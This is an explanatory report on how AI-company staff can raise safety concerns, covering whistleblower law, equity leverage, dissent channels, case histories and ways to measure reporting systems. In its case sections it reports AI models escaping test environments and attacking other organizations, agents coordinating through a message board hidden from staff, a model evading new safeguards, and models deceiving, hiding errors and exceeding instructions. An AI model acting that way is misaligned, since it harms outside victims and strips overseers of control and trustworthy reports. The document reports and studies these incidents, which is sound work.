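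Dodd-Frank protects employees from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. If two accountants find the same false entry and are both fired after telling their chief financial officer, only the one who wrote to the SEC first can use the law. Allison Herren Lee, a former SEC commissioner, says in Schweller (2024), *Internal Whistleblowers Make up Over 90% of Corporate Retaliation Cases*, that the court ruling that set this limit created a "perverse incentive" to sidestep a company's own efforts to fix problems.

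People may have responded to that incentive. Crowell & Moring's *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018* shows that tips to the SEC rose about 18% in the year of the ruling, from 4,484 to 5,282, which was roughly twice the average yearly growth since 2012. The agency thought the ruling might be part of the reason. But the SEC also made its two largest whistleblower awards that year, which probably encouraged tips too.

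The first accountant could still turn to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects internal reports, mainly at public companies. Its remedies are generally more limited, according to Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents employees. Neither law would help the engineer much, because both mainly cover securities and related violations. A monitor that stops early isn't such a violation, although telling investors that it covers every session might be.

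### Where the 95% comes from

People who advise against internal reporting often cite a figure about retaliation. AIWI, for instance, wrote that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had first reported internally.

The figure appears to come from court decisions, not from the SEC. Kohn and colleagues collected decisions published from 2010 to 2018 in retaliation cases under Dodd-Frank and Sarbanes-Oxley. In the 102 cases where the record made clear how the person had reported, 91% of people said they suffered retaliation only for reporting internally, 5% only for going to the government, and 4% for doing both. The retaliation was ruled illegal in 19 cases, and in 18 of those (95%) the person had reported only internally.

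Kohn and colleagues conclude that internal reporters face higher rates of retaliation. But to calculate a rate, they would need to know how many people reported internally and how many reported externally, including those who faced no retaliation. Each row of this table describes 1,000 imaginary reporters.

| Reported only inside | Went outside | Retaliation against insiders-only | Retaliation against those who went outside | Inside-only share of retaliation cases |
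|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910 | 90 | 10% (91 people) | 10% (9 people) | 91% |
| 980 | 20 | 10% (98 people) | 50% (10 people) | 91% |
| 700 | 300 | 13% (91 people) | 3% (9 people) | 91% |

The share is the same whether the two routes are equally risky, going outside is five times as risky, or staying inside is more than four times as risky.

Nobody has the counts needed to choose between these rows, but most people seem to report internally first. AIWI cites a 2021 figure that 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers had done so. Since that figure includes only people who went to the SEC, the proportion among everyone who raises a concern is presumably higher.

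A better argument that reporting externally can be safer is that a person can report to the SEC anonymously, and an employer that never learns of the report has no reason to retaliate. Kohn and colleagues think this has helped protect external whistleblowers. They may well be right, but the court cases can't show how much anonymity helps. Those cases also leave out everyone who settled early, couldn't afford a lawyer, or decided that suing wasn't worth it.

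### What California requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is written for AI companies. AIWI says the law requires an anonymous internal channel, monthly progress updates to the reporter during an investigation, quarterly reports to officers and directors, and a yearly notice to staff about their rights. Reports about senior leaders need a separate process. The quarterly reports may be the most useful requirement, because they make it harder for directors to claim later that they weren't told.

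The law's special protections are for "covered employees," those whose job includes dealing with critical safety risks. An engineer who tests models probably qualifies, but a designer who notices the same gap may not. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. OpenAI doesn't restrict who may use its anonymous channel for these concerns, which AIWI takes as a sign that the company counts all employees as covered. Open access is welcome, but it doesn't necessarily give everyone the right to sue.

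The law also sets a high threshold for warnings about danger. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the threshold as a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The engineer would need good reason to believe that a model that turns off a logging tool could lead to harm on that scale.

An engineer who reports a safety gap has an easier case for protection if the gap breaks a law. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) explains that a statute older than SB 53, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, protects employees who report lawbreaking to the government or within their company. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish under it, so violating a framework may well count as lawbreaking. If the framework is merely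 inadequate, or the head of testing weighed the risk and accepted it, the engineer again has to argue that the risk is catastrophic.

Bullock and Arnold want the law to protect warnings about serious dangers even when nobody has broken a rule. They also oppose making protection depend on a breach of company policy, because companies would then have a reason to write weak policies. Under that standard, staff could make a protected report if their company broke a promise to monitor every session, but not if it had never made any promise.

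### New York, Washington and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. An employee who saw her company hide an incident could then report it as a violation of the law. New York may also protect her if no law is broken. Sayidali and colleagues single it out as the exception among states, which mostly protect only reports of legal violations.

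A stronger proposal was before Congress but had not passed as of August 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees of AI companies who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, whether internally or to the government, and would stop companies from forcing employees' claims into private arbitration. The bill went to the Senate's health and labor committee, and 22 groups wrote to its chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill and extended them to contractors.

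By September, Congress had almost no chance left to act on AI before the November elections, according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Congress could also weaken existing state protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. Depending on the final wording, that could include SB 53's protections for people who report concerns.

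Even Grassley's bill may not cover some people who are well placed to find problems, including evaluators whom a company contracts to test its models and employees who report violations of state AI laws (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). Unpaid outside researchers have even less protection, and a company can retaliate against them by closing their accounts.

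*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) says the European Union's AI Act builds on an existing whistleblower directive and lets people complain to a market surveillance authority about violations. The directive's protection for AI Act reports was due to apply from August 2, 2026. It also covers people who report internally, so an engineer in Paris wouldn't face the choice that *Digital Realty* created. But her report would still have to concern a suspected violation of the Act, and the directive would probably do little for an engineer in California.

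### Shares and silence

Pay in shares can bias reviewers, and it also gives AI companies leverage over reporters.

In 2024 OpenAI asked Daniel Kokotajlo, a departing researcher, to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Keeping his vested equity, which he had already earned, initially depended on signing. Gantt, in *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*, puts the equity's value at about $1.7 million, while Sayidali and colleagues say nearly $2 million. Kokotajlo refused to sign, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

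Whistleblowers wrote to the SEC that other OpenAI agreements required staff to get approval before disclosing information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward for doing so. OpenAI says it has since fixed the agreements, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*.

Terms like these can silence people even when no court would enforce them, because many employees don't know that. Grassley's bill would make such terms unenforceable against a whistleblower, but she would first have to risk speaking. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 goes further in securities by making it a violation to impose a silencing agreement at all, and one case led to an $18 million penalty. Sayidali and colleagues want the same approach for AI.

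Unvested shares, which an employee earns only by staying, put pressure on current employees. Suppose the engineer receives a $2 million grant that vests in equal parts over four years. If the company dismisses her after one year, she loses $1.5 million. A court could later award her lost salary but decide that the value of a private company's shares was too speculative to include.

The shares she has already earned may not be safe either. Staff at a private company often depend on occasional sales arranged by the company, known as tender offers, to sell their shares. A company might exclude someone from the next sale without changing her job or salary. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to state explicitly that taking back equity can be unlawful retaliation. Congress should probably say the same about exclusion from a sale.

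### A channel that has to settle the dispute

All these protections help the engineer after she has taken a risk. She would need less protection if someone else could argue her case.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a dissent channel for technical staff. Using it would start a process for resolving the disagreement, whereas some existing government channels only require that leaders learn that someone disagrees. The proposal is for a hypothetical US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match or exceed people at every kind of mental work), but a company could adopt much of it.

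The proposal draws on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure for differing professional opinions. Three people with relevant expertise, preferably from outside the dissenter's chain of command, would review the case. The dissenter could stay anonymous by having a surrogate represent her, and could appeal if she thought the panel hadn't dealt with her concern.

This would help most when the head of testing already knew about the gap and decided to launch anyway. OpenAI's reviewers can close such a case without judging the risk estimate, but a dissent panel would have to judge it. The surrogate might be a senior researcher from another team who could explain the two unexplained incidents, challenge the estimate, and keep pressing after the engineer returned to her normal work.

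Even with a surrogate, the head of testing might guess which member of a team of four was behind the case. The surrogate would also have to relay every technical question to the engineer, which would slow the process. People have sometimes suffered retaliation for using government dissent channels, even though the rules prohibit such retaliation. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that it is unclear whether federal whistleblower law covers use of these channels. A company that copied the idea would need to set a deadline for the panel and decide whether the release could go ahead in the meantime.

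### Inside or outside first?

Companies want to hear concerns first so they can deal with the problem directly, as JD Supra points out. Internal reports may also save them money. Security Magazine describes research in which companies with more hotline reports had 6.9% fewer pending material lawsuits over the next three years, though well-run companies may simply have both more reports and fewer lawsuits.

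Lawyers for whistleblowers worry more about what happens to the reporter. Outten & Golden's *SEC Whistleblower Practice* acknowledges some benefits of internal reporting but warns that it carries a great risk of retaliation, and that the SEC's protections begin only once someone has reported to the SEC. The National Whistleblower Center generally advises people to avoid internal channels, especially if company lawyers handle the reports. These advisers have interests too. Stephen Kohn, who chairs the center, is a founding partner of a law firm that represents whistleblowers. But the center is right to point out that company lawyers' duty is to the company.

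For a suspected securities violation, a lawyer may recommend reporting to the company and the SEC at the same time, so that the company can start fixing the problem while the employee gains Dodd-Frank's protection. Employees have no equally clear place to report an AI safety concern that doesn't involve breaking the law. Bullock and Arnold suggested that California set up a secure hotline or office for such reports, with procedures for acting on them.

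AIWI recommends that employees talk to an independent lawyer before escalating a high-stakes concern. With ten days to go, the engineer could spend the first day asking a lawyer what her contract allows, which laws cover her, and which records she may lawfully keep. On the second day she could report the gap to Compliance in writing, while there was still time to read the fifty records.

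## What happened when AI company staff raised warnings?

Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked other organizations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The New York Times reported the exchange that September, in an article that Business Standard republished as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

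### The emails about monitoring

The employees worried that OpenAI couldn't gauge how advanced the models were or keep them secure. The Times saw the messages, so the warning is documented. The claim that OpenAI added no safeguards in response comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously.

The executives who answered remain unnamed. A longer Chinese account of the Times article, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), adds that employees said OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make many everyday security decisions. They said the chief executive, Sam Altman, wasn't deeply involved. Staff had raised other security concerns for months, and the two employees said the company ignored these concerns or acted too slowly.

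OpenAI staff later told a security conference that AI agents had worked together for months before the attack, leaving each other notes on a message board that employees didn't know about (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own tests.

OpenAI has since confirmed part of what the employees said. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it explained that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. Monitoring the rest might have exposed the message board, since OpenAI had months to find it. But more monitoring might not have been enough, because in September another model got past OpenAI's new safeguards and reached the internet.

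More monitoring would also have required more computing. OpenAI now estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. But experts told Forlini that the computing used to investigate the attack probably cost $4 million to $15 million, not counting any harm to the victims or delay to other work.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for them. He acknowledged that OpenAI needed to move faster and said it had slowed some AI development.

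The employees noticed a problem and raised it with people who could act. The path seems to have failed at the next step, because neither account describes anyone checking whether they were right. A tight schedule is a reason to review a warning quickly, but it doesn't show that the warning is wrong. Writing directly to executives may even have worked against the employees, since they had no reviewer's finding to support their concern. If OpenAI did review the warning, publishing its conclusions would help the company's case.

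### The same report by two routes

Security researchers outside OpenAI had similar trouble. In September 2026, Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy risks, and his team found a flaw that could expose a user's private ChatGPT conversations on a compromised device. They reported it through OpenAI's official program for such discoveries. According to 凤凰网, Wardle said the report made no progress until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. They responded promptly and passed it to the right engineers, and OpenAI fixed the flaw.

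The engineers could evidently judge the report and act on it once they had it. The official program failed to get it to them, and Wardle's friends made up for that. A junior employee worried about another team's monitor may not have such friends.

In July the security firm Hacktron had reported a way into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI initially questioned the firm's methods, and Stuckey criticized its researchers in a shared message channel. He later apologized, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. Pusateri said OpenAI acts immediately on the flaws researchers report, which is hard to reconcile with either account.

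### Warnings that reached the board

Other OpenAI employees took their concerns to the directors. Reuters spoke to five people familiar with the matter for *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), published by AsiaOne. Even before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, some staff thought OpenAI's controls were so lax that foreign governments could obtain sensitive information about its technology fairly easily. For example, anyone with access to its code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work.

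They told top leaders and the board. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive at OpenAI, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. This came more than three and a half years after the staff's warnings, and the attack on Hugging Face a month earlier seems a likelier cause than those warnings.

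In October, federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Several former employees said they weren't surprised. The charge doesn't prove the earlier warnings right, because a hidden recording device has little to do with who can read the code. But according to a court filing, the engineer also used an internal AI tool to look up documents about executives' travel, which is closer to what the staff had complained about.

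OpenAI says it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security program is working. It also says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository doesn't contain its model weights.

The staff routed their complaint as well as anybody could, but the board still doesn't seem to have forced a change. Directors who hear a complaint in conversation can sympathize and take no action. That would be harder if the complaint came with a reviewer's recommendation and a deadline for management to respond.

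### Who triggered the August pause?

Immediately after the attack on Hugging Face that summer, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It later stopped for two weeks the reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, of the latest models it planned to release. When it announced this on August 18, its largest planned training run was still on hold. Forlini reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

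OpenAI gave two reasons for pausing work, and neither was a warning from staff. The first was the attack, which Altman said had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The second was a set of recent evaluations and expert assessments. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, says these led the company to conclude the night before that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks. The company paused all internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

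Employees presumably ran those evaluations, so in a sense staff did raise the alarm. But they had a large advantage over the two who wrote the emails. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during the development of any model that reached the Critical level, so nobody had to persuade an executive that the result mattered. The company also acted because it couldn't rule the danger out. The two who wrote the emails had no such rule for poor monitoring, and apparently had to show that the danger was worth a delay.

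Staff may also have influenced the pause indirectly. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Four people who held or had held senior safety or ethics roles had recently left, including the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. Axios doesn't give their reasons, so we can't assume all four left in protest.

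The pause was fairly short for GPT-6 Astra, the model that had helped to cause it. OpenAI released the model on September 3, 27 days after its warning, and confirmed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI said it had significantly strengthened the protections against misuse. In August it also announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023. Updating an old document is reasonable, but a threshold set in advance protects people only if the company doesn't relax it when a model gets close to it.

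A new OpenAI rule gives staff a limited power to stop work. When the company's monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Nobody has to volunteer a concern or prove that the model is dangerous. But the rule covers only what the monitoring detects, so it wouldn't have helped someone who complained that the monitoring missed things.

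### The model OpenAI didn't release

The most encouraging case is GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI canceled because researchers had raised safety concerns, according to 凤凰网. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but confirmed on September 28, 2026, that it would not. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the problems came up in internal testing.

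None of these accounts identifies who made the decision, though OpenAI's leaders normally have the final say. On the public evidence, the concern got through all five steps. Researchers noticed a problem and raised it, somebody judged it serious, and the company gave up a release that was a few weeks away.

Circumstances favored the researchers, though. The week before, OpenAI had disclosed that a model had evaded its new safeguards, and had again paused training of its most advanced models. It had also released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so it probably gave up less by canceling an improved version than it would have by canceling the original. A researcher who reported the same findings in the spring might have been told that the tests needed to move faster.

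OpenAI had also begun to disclose more about its models' behavior. The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026) reports that in mid-September the company disclosed six new incidents under a new framework for reporting misalignment, meaning behavior that departs from what a model's developers intend. In some incidents, models hid errors. Regular disclosure could help employees, because someone who sees a model hide a mistake can point to a published case and ask why this one is different. It would probably have done less for the employees who sent the emails, because they were reporting a weakness in OpenAI's own precautions when there was no incident to disclose.

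### Resignations and staff alarm

Some employees have objected publicly when they left. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote on X that AI companies were "gambling with our lives." He objected to the race to build AI systems that can improve themselves. *'Gambling with our lives'*, a CNN report carried by KSL, describes Coxon as relatively junior. His post gained attention after Evan Hubinger, a more senior Anthropic employee, said that Coxon was correct. Hubinger later added that, according to Anthropic's own Risk Report, present models are unlikely to gain the kind of power Coxon feared.

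Anthropic replied that it has always been open about the risks and builds models with some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. CNN doesn't say whether Coxon raised these concerns inside the company before resigning, so the case shows little about Anthropic's escalation path.

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI is more telling because of his job. He says he led the writing of the safety reports for the company's major launches, and so knew what it had tested. In an essay in The Atlantic, he called its culture "broken" and objected to its habit of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving the guardrails. This approach "guarantees periodic failures," he wrote, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI said it continues to improve its safety measures.

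A hotline is little help with an objection to company strategy like Robinson's. The people who would have to act on the objection chose the strategy, and an investigator would find that everybody had followed it. The company could still ask its board to hear the argument and respond in writing.

By November the disagreement had spread well beyond a few people. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who described the internal debates at the two companies. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some wanted to keep those models internal, while others wanted to stop training new ones. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared the companies would put profit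 ahead of safety.

These sources weren't a random sample, and the most worried were probably the most eager to talk. But executives can't easily claim they haven't heard the concern. They still have to judge it and act, and both companies say they are doing so. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for a recent model to allow for more security. That delay may be another case in which a warning worked, but Anthropic hasn't said who asked for it.

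### Older cases at other companies

AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up* gathers 22 cases from AI and large technology companies, six with named whistleblowers and 16 in which people spoke anonymously through journalists. AIWI relied on public sources and didn't ask the companies to confirm them. Three of the cases show how a concern can stall at companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic.

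| | What staff raised | Who heard it inside | What followed | Where it seems to have stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Jones, Microsoft | The company's image generator could produce violent and sexualized pictures | Microsoft | Jones went to the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate. Microsoft updated some safety features but kept the product on the market | Acting, until Jones went outside |
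| Timnit Gebru, Google | Research on the risks of AI | A manager, who approved it | Executives blocked publication and, by AIWI's account, pushed Gebru out. Google later changed its AI ethics function | Judging, when executives overruled the manager |
| Safety staff, xAI | Concerns about child safety | xAI | The company didn't act, according to AIWI | Acting |

A review can also fail when nobody inside objects, or when those who object lose the argument. AIWI describes a Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with minors. Meta's legal team, engineers and chief ethicist had all approved it. After the document became public in August 2025, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies. As with GAO's fake device, each group may have relied on the others to stop the policy.

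### Why the public record looks so bad

Almost everything known about these cases comes from someone who was dissatisfied or from a company defending itself. If an engineer reports a problem with a monitor and a colleague fixes it within days, she has no reason to call a journalist, and the journalist would have little reason to write about it.

Public cases can badly distort the record of how a company handles concerns. Suppose a company receives 200 serious concerns, deals properly with 180 and mishandles 20. If the press learns of ten of the mishandled concerns and two of the others, 83% of the public cases are failures, although the company dealt properly with 90% of the concerns it received.

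AIWI's collection has the same problem. It summarizes a sample of five of the anonymous cases, and found that in each one internal channels were missing, inadequate or part of the complaint. But people whose channels worked would seldom have gone to a journalist. AIWI also found that all six named cases led to some change at the company, but disclosures that change nothing are less likely to become well known, so this doesn't show that speaking publicly usually works.

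Hindsight adds to the distortion. The two emails about monitoring became news because an attack followed. OpenAI's executives may also have received warnings that spring about harms that never happened, and nobody outside the company can say how many. The emails deserved a proper review anyway, but their accuracy doesn't show how often such warnings are right.

Bad companies can also look better than they are. Failures that haven't yet hurt anyone may stay hidden for years, and employees who are afraid won't talk. According to AIWI, OpenAI's security team used a special version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages to work out which employees could have seen leaked information. If a tool like that deters people from speaking to the press, fewer failures will become public even if the company handles concerns no better.

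OpenAI accounts for six of AIWI's 16 anonymous cases and for most of the cases above. It may handle warnings worse than its competitors, but it also makes ChatGPT, and journalists watch it closely. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former employee who refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement, told the Times that OpenAI's safety measures seemed very poor but other AI companies weren't much better.

Accounts of the apparent successes have a different bias, because most come from the companies. OpenAI announced its August pause while it and Anthropic were preparing to go public, when each wanted to look responsible. The pause was real, but the public knows about it because OpenAI chose to describe it. The company has disclosed much less about what happened to the two emails.

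## How can anyone tell whether a path works?

Tracking every sound concern from the person who notices it to the person who acts would show how a company handles concerns better than news stories do. If each of the five steps succeeds 80% of the time, about 33 of every 100 sound concerns lead to action. The table shows how that number changes when some steps get better or worse.

| | Notice | Raise | Route | Judge | Act | Acted on, of 100 |
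|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step alike | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 33 |
| The same, with perfect reviewers | 80% | 80% | 80% | 100% | 80% | 41 |
| Every step somewhat better | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 59 |
| Silent staff | 90% | 40% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 26 |
| Silent staff, with perfect reviewers | 90% | 40% | 90% | 100% | 90% | 29 |
| Less silent staff | 90% | 60% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 39 |

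The percentages are invented, but they illustrate that raising a step's success rate by ten percentage points always helps most at the weakest step. At the company where staff tend to stay silent, perfect reviewers would get only about three more concerns through, while persuading more people to speak up would get 13 more.

Silence also makes a company's records look better, because a company can usually count a concern only after somebody has raised it. In the first row, 64 concerns are raised and 33 lead to action, so the company's recorded success rate is 51%. With silent staff, only 36 are raised and 26 lead to action, so the recorded rate is 73% even though the company acts on fewer problems.

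Real steps aren't independent either. Suppose half of all concerns are easy, such as a bug in the reporter's own code, and pass each step 95% of the time. The other half are awkward, such as a reason to postpone a launch, and pass 65% of the time. The two rates still average 80%, but now 44 of 100 concerns get through. Only 12% of the awkward concerns do, and the awkward ones are probably those that matter most. The steps also affect each other over time, because people who see reports lead nowhere stop making them.

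### More reports, fewer lawsuits

The number of reports is easy to count but hard to interpret. If a company receives 10 reports, it may have 20 problems, of which staff report half, or 100 problems, of which they report a tenth.

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, tested whether a high volume of internal reports mainly reflects bad behavior or problems caught early. They obtained nearly two million reports made to more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies from NAVEX. Companies with more reports should later have faced more fines and lawsuits under the first explanation, and fewer under the second. They had fewer government fines and material lawsuits, and the amounts involved were smaller.

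The difference was modest. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* gives figures from an earlier version of the research. Companies that used their systems more by one standard deviation (roughly the typical gap between a company and the average) had 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 9.1% less in settlements. For a company that would otherwise have had 26 lawsuits, that is one fewer. Over three years, settlements were 20.4% lower, according to Security Magazine.

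In their 2018 summary, *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, Stubben and Welch took a high number of reports as a sign that management is trying to get ahead of problems. That goes further than the data allow, because good managers may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits. The researchers controlled for related differences between companies, but they couldn't choose which companies had busier hotlines or read the text of the reports. NAVEX, which supplied the data, sells hotlines, so the finding suits its business.

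Most of the reports were also unlike the engineer's. Personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination made up 54.9% of all reports, workplace safety made up 8.1%, and accounting, the subject for which American law requires these channels, made up only 0.7%. The mix also shifted with events outside the companies. The share of accounting reports fell after the Dodd-Frank Act began rewarding people for going to the government in 2010, and the share about personnel matters peaked in 2017, around the time of the #MeToo movement. If an AI company's safety reports doubled after a competitor's accident, the company would need to be careful about attributing the increase to changes in its own risks or reporting channel.

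Small numbers make this worse. NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2026) puts the median at 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025, a record. At that rate, a company with 5,000 employees would receive about 82 reports a year. If 8% of them concerned the safety of its models, it would have about seven such reports, and chance alone could easily make that anything from two to 12. A count that low can't show whether this year was better than last year, though several years of zero reports should still worry the board.

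### Calling the hotline to see who answers

A direct way to test a channel is to use it. *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020) reports the full results of the test inquiries that found obstacles at a fifth of companies. About 10% of companies also failed to respond promptly.

Soltes randomly chose 250 of 685 large and mid-sized American companies and wrote four inquiries, about bribery, manipulated accounts, harassment and discrimination. Compliance officers from companies outside the sample helped make the inquiries realistic, partly by making them less tidy. The inquiries went in through web forms or email over two months, in random order, and each company had two weeks to reply. Automatic acknowledgments didn't count as replies.

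Some of the obstacles compromised anonymity. One company's "anonymous" hotline accepted only emails sent from identifiable company accounts. At another, the employee who answered the phone said it was the wrong number, then used caller ID to call back and offer to take an anonymous report. The written codes of 13% of companies discouraged anonymity, and companies with more regulatory violations in the previous three years were more likely to discourage it.

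The replies also give some indication of how well companies judge a concern. In the bribery inquiry, a city council member who could influence zoning decisions had asked to use the company's parking lot for his child's school. Most companies wanted more information, but 46 gave a definite answer without it, split about evenly between approving the request and refusing it. The facts were the same, so at least some of these companies must have applied a poor rule or applied a good one carelessly.

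The test couldn't follow a case to its end. The university's lawyers worried about misleading companies, so the inquiries described things that might happen and left little to investigate. A hotline can take reports well even when the company doesn't investigate them properly. Soltes quotes an audit manager at the security company ADT, whose hotline received more than 100 allegations of fraud a year that nobody adequately investigated before 2014. At least seven calls over two years had pointed to one scheme, which cost the company more than $100,000. Acting on the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

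Two weeks is also a generous limit for an AI company. A reply on the thirteenth day would have counted as timely in the study, but it would reach the engineer three days after the release.

### Older fields rarely test themselves

Most hospitals and review boards have not found out whether their arrangements work, despite having had decades to do so. In the national hospital survey, the share of hospitals that formally evaluated their ethics consultation service fell from 28.0% in 2000 to 19.1%.

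Institutional review boards (IRBs) are inspected, but not often. GAO's 2023 report found that the HHS office responsible for protecting research subjects aimed for three or four routine inspections a year. More than 1,600 organizations reported running boards that reviewed HHS-supported research, so inspecting each organization once would take about 400 years at four a year. The Food and Drug Administration averaged 133 inspections a year. HHS officials said their recent inspections had found no major systemic problems, but GAO couldn't tell whether that was because there were few problems or few inspections.

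Inspections don't show whether boards protect research subjects, and GAO acknowledged that this is hard to measure. There are no validated measures, and the sponsor, the institution and the researchers also act as safeguards, so the absence of injuries can't easily be credited to the board. Experts have suggested indirect tests, such as having peers sit in on meetings, sending boards mock proposals with known ethical flaws, and asking subjects whether they feel protected. The 2009 undercover test with a fake device was a crude version of the mock proposal test.

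GAO recommended that HHS gather experts to examine such approaches and adopt them where appropriate. HHS held the meetings, including a public one in October 2024 on four possible methods, but adopted none of the methods. GAO has closed the recommendation as implemented because HHS did what GAO asked. The HHS inspector general had made a similar recommendation in 1998.

### What an AI company could publish

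AI companies could start with simpler figures. AIWI's *AI Companies*, an appeal to their leaders, lists several that would show whether a reporting system works, including how many reporters later left the company. Publishing such figures is fairly normal elsewhere. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published whistleblowing statistics, most of them in the annual report.

A useful set for an AI company might look like this:

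| Figure | What it helps to show | How a company could flatter itself |
|---|---|---|
| Safety reports per 100 employees | Whether people use the channel | Count personnel complaints as safety reports |
| Share of reports made anonymously | Whether reporters trust the company with their names | Make anonymous reporting awkward |
| Time to a real answer | Whether answers arrive while they can still matter | Send a quick reply that settles nothing |
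| Share of reports that led to a change | Whether judging and acting work | Count changes of wording |
| Retaliation complaints, and reporters who left within a year | Whether speaking up is safe | Count only complaints it has upheld |
| Share of drills handled correctly | Whether a known problem gets through | Run easy drills, or warn the reviewers |

Most of these figures are hard to interpret alone. A falling anonymity rate could reflect growing trust, or it could mean that people who needed anonymity have stopped reporting. A company with no retaliation complaints may be treating reporters well or scaring them out of complaining. An anonymous survey would help to separate these explanations if it asked staff whether they know the channel, would use it, and have ever kept a serious concern to themselves. Staff would have to believe that the survey was anonymous. One former insider told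 AIWI that managers automatically learned who had taken training on internal whistleblowing, which is likely to discourage people from taking it.

Averages can also hide the delays that matter. Even if the median safety report gets an answer in four days, one in ten may wait three months. A more useful figure would be the share of concerns answered before the decision they were about, which in the engineer's case means before the tenth day.

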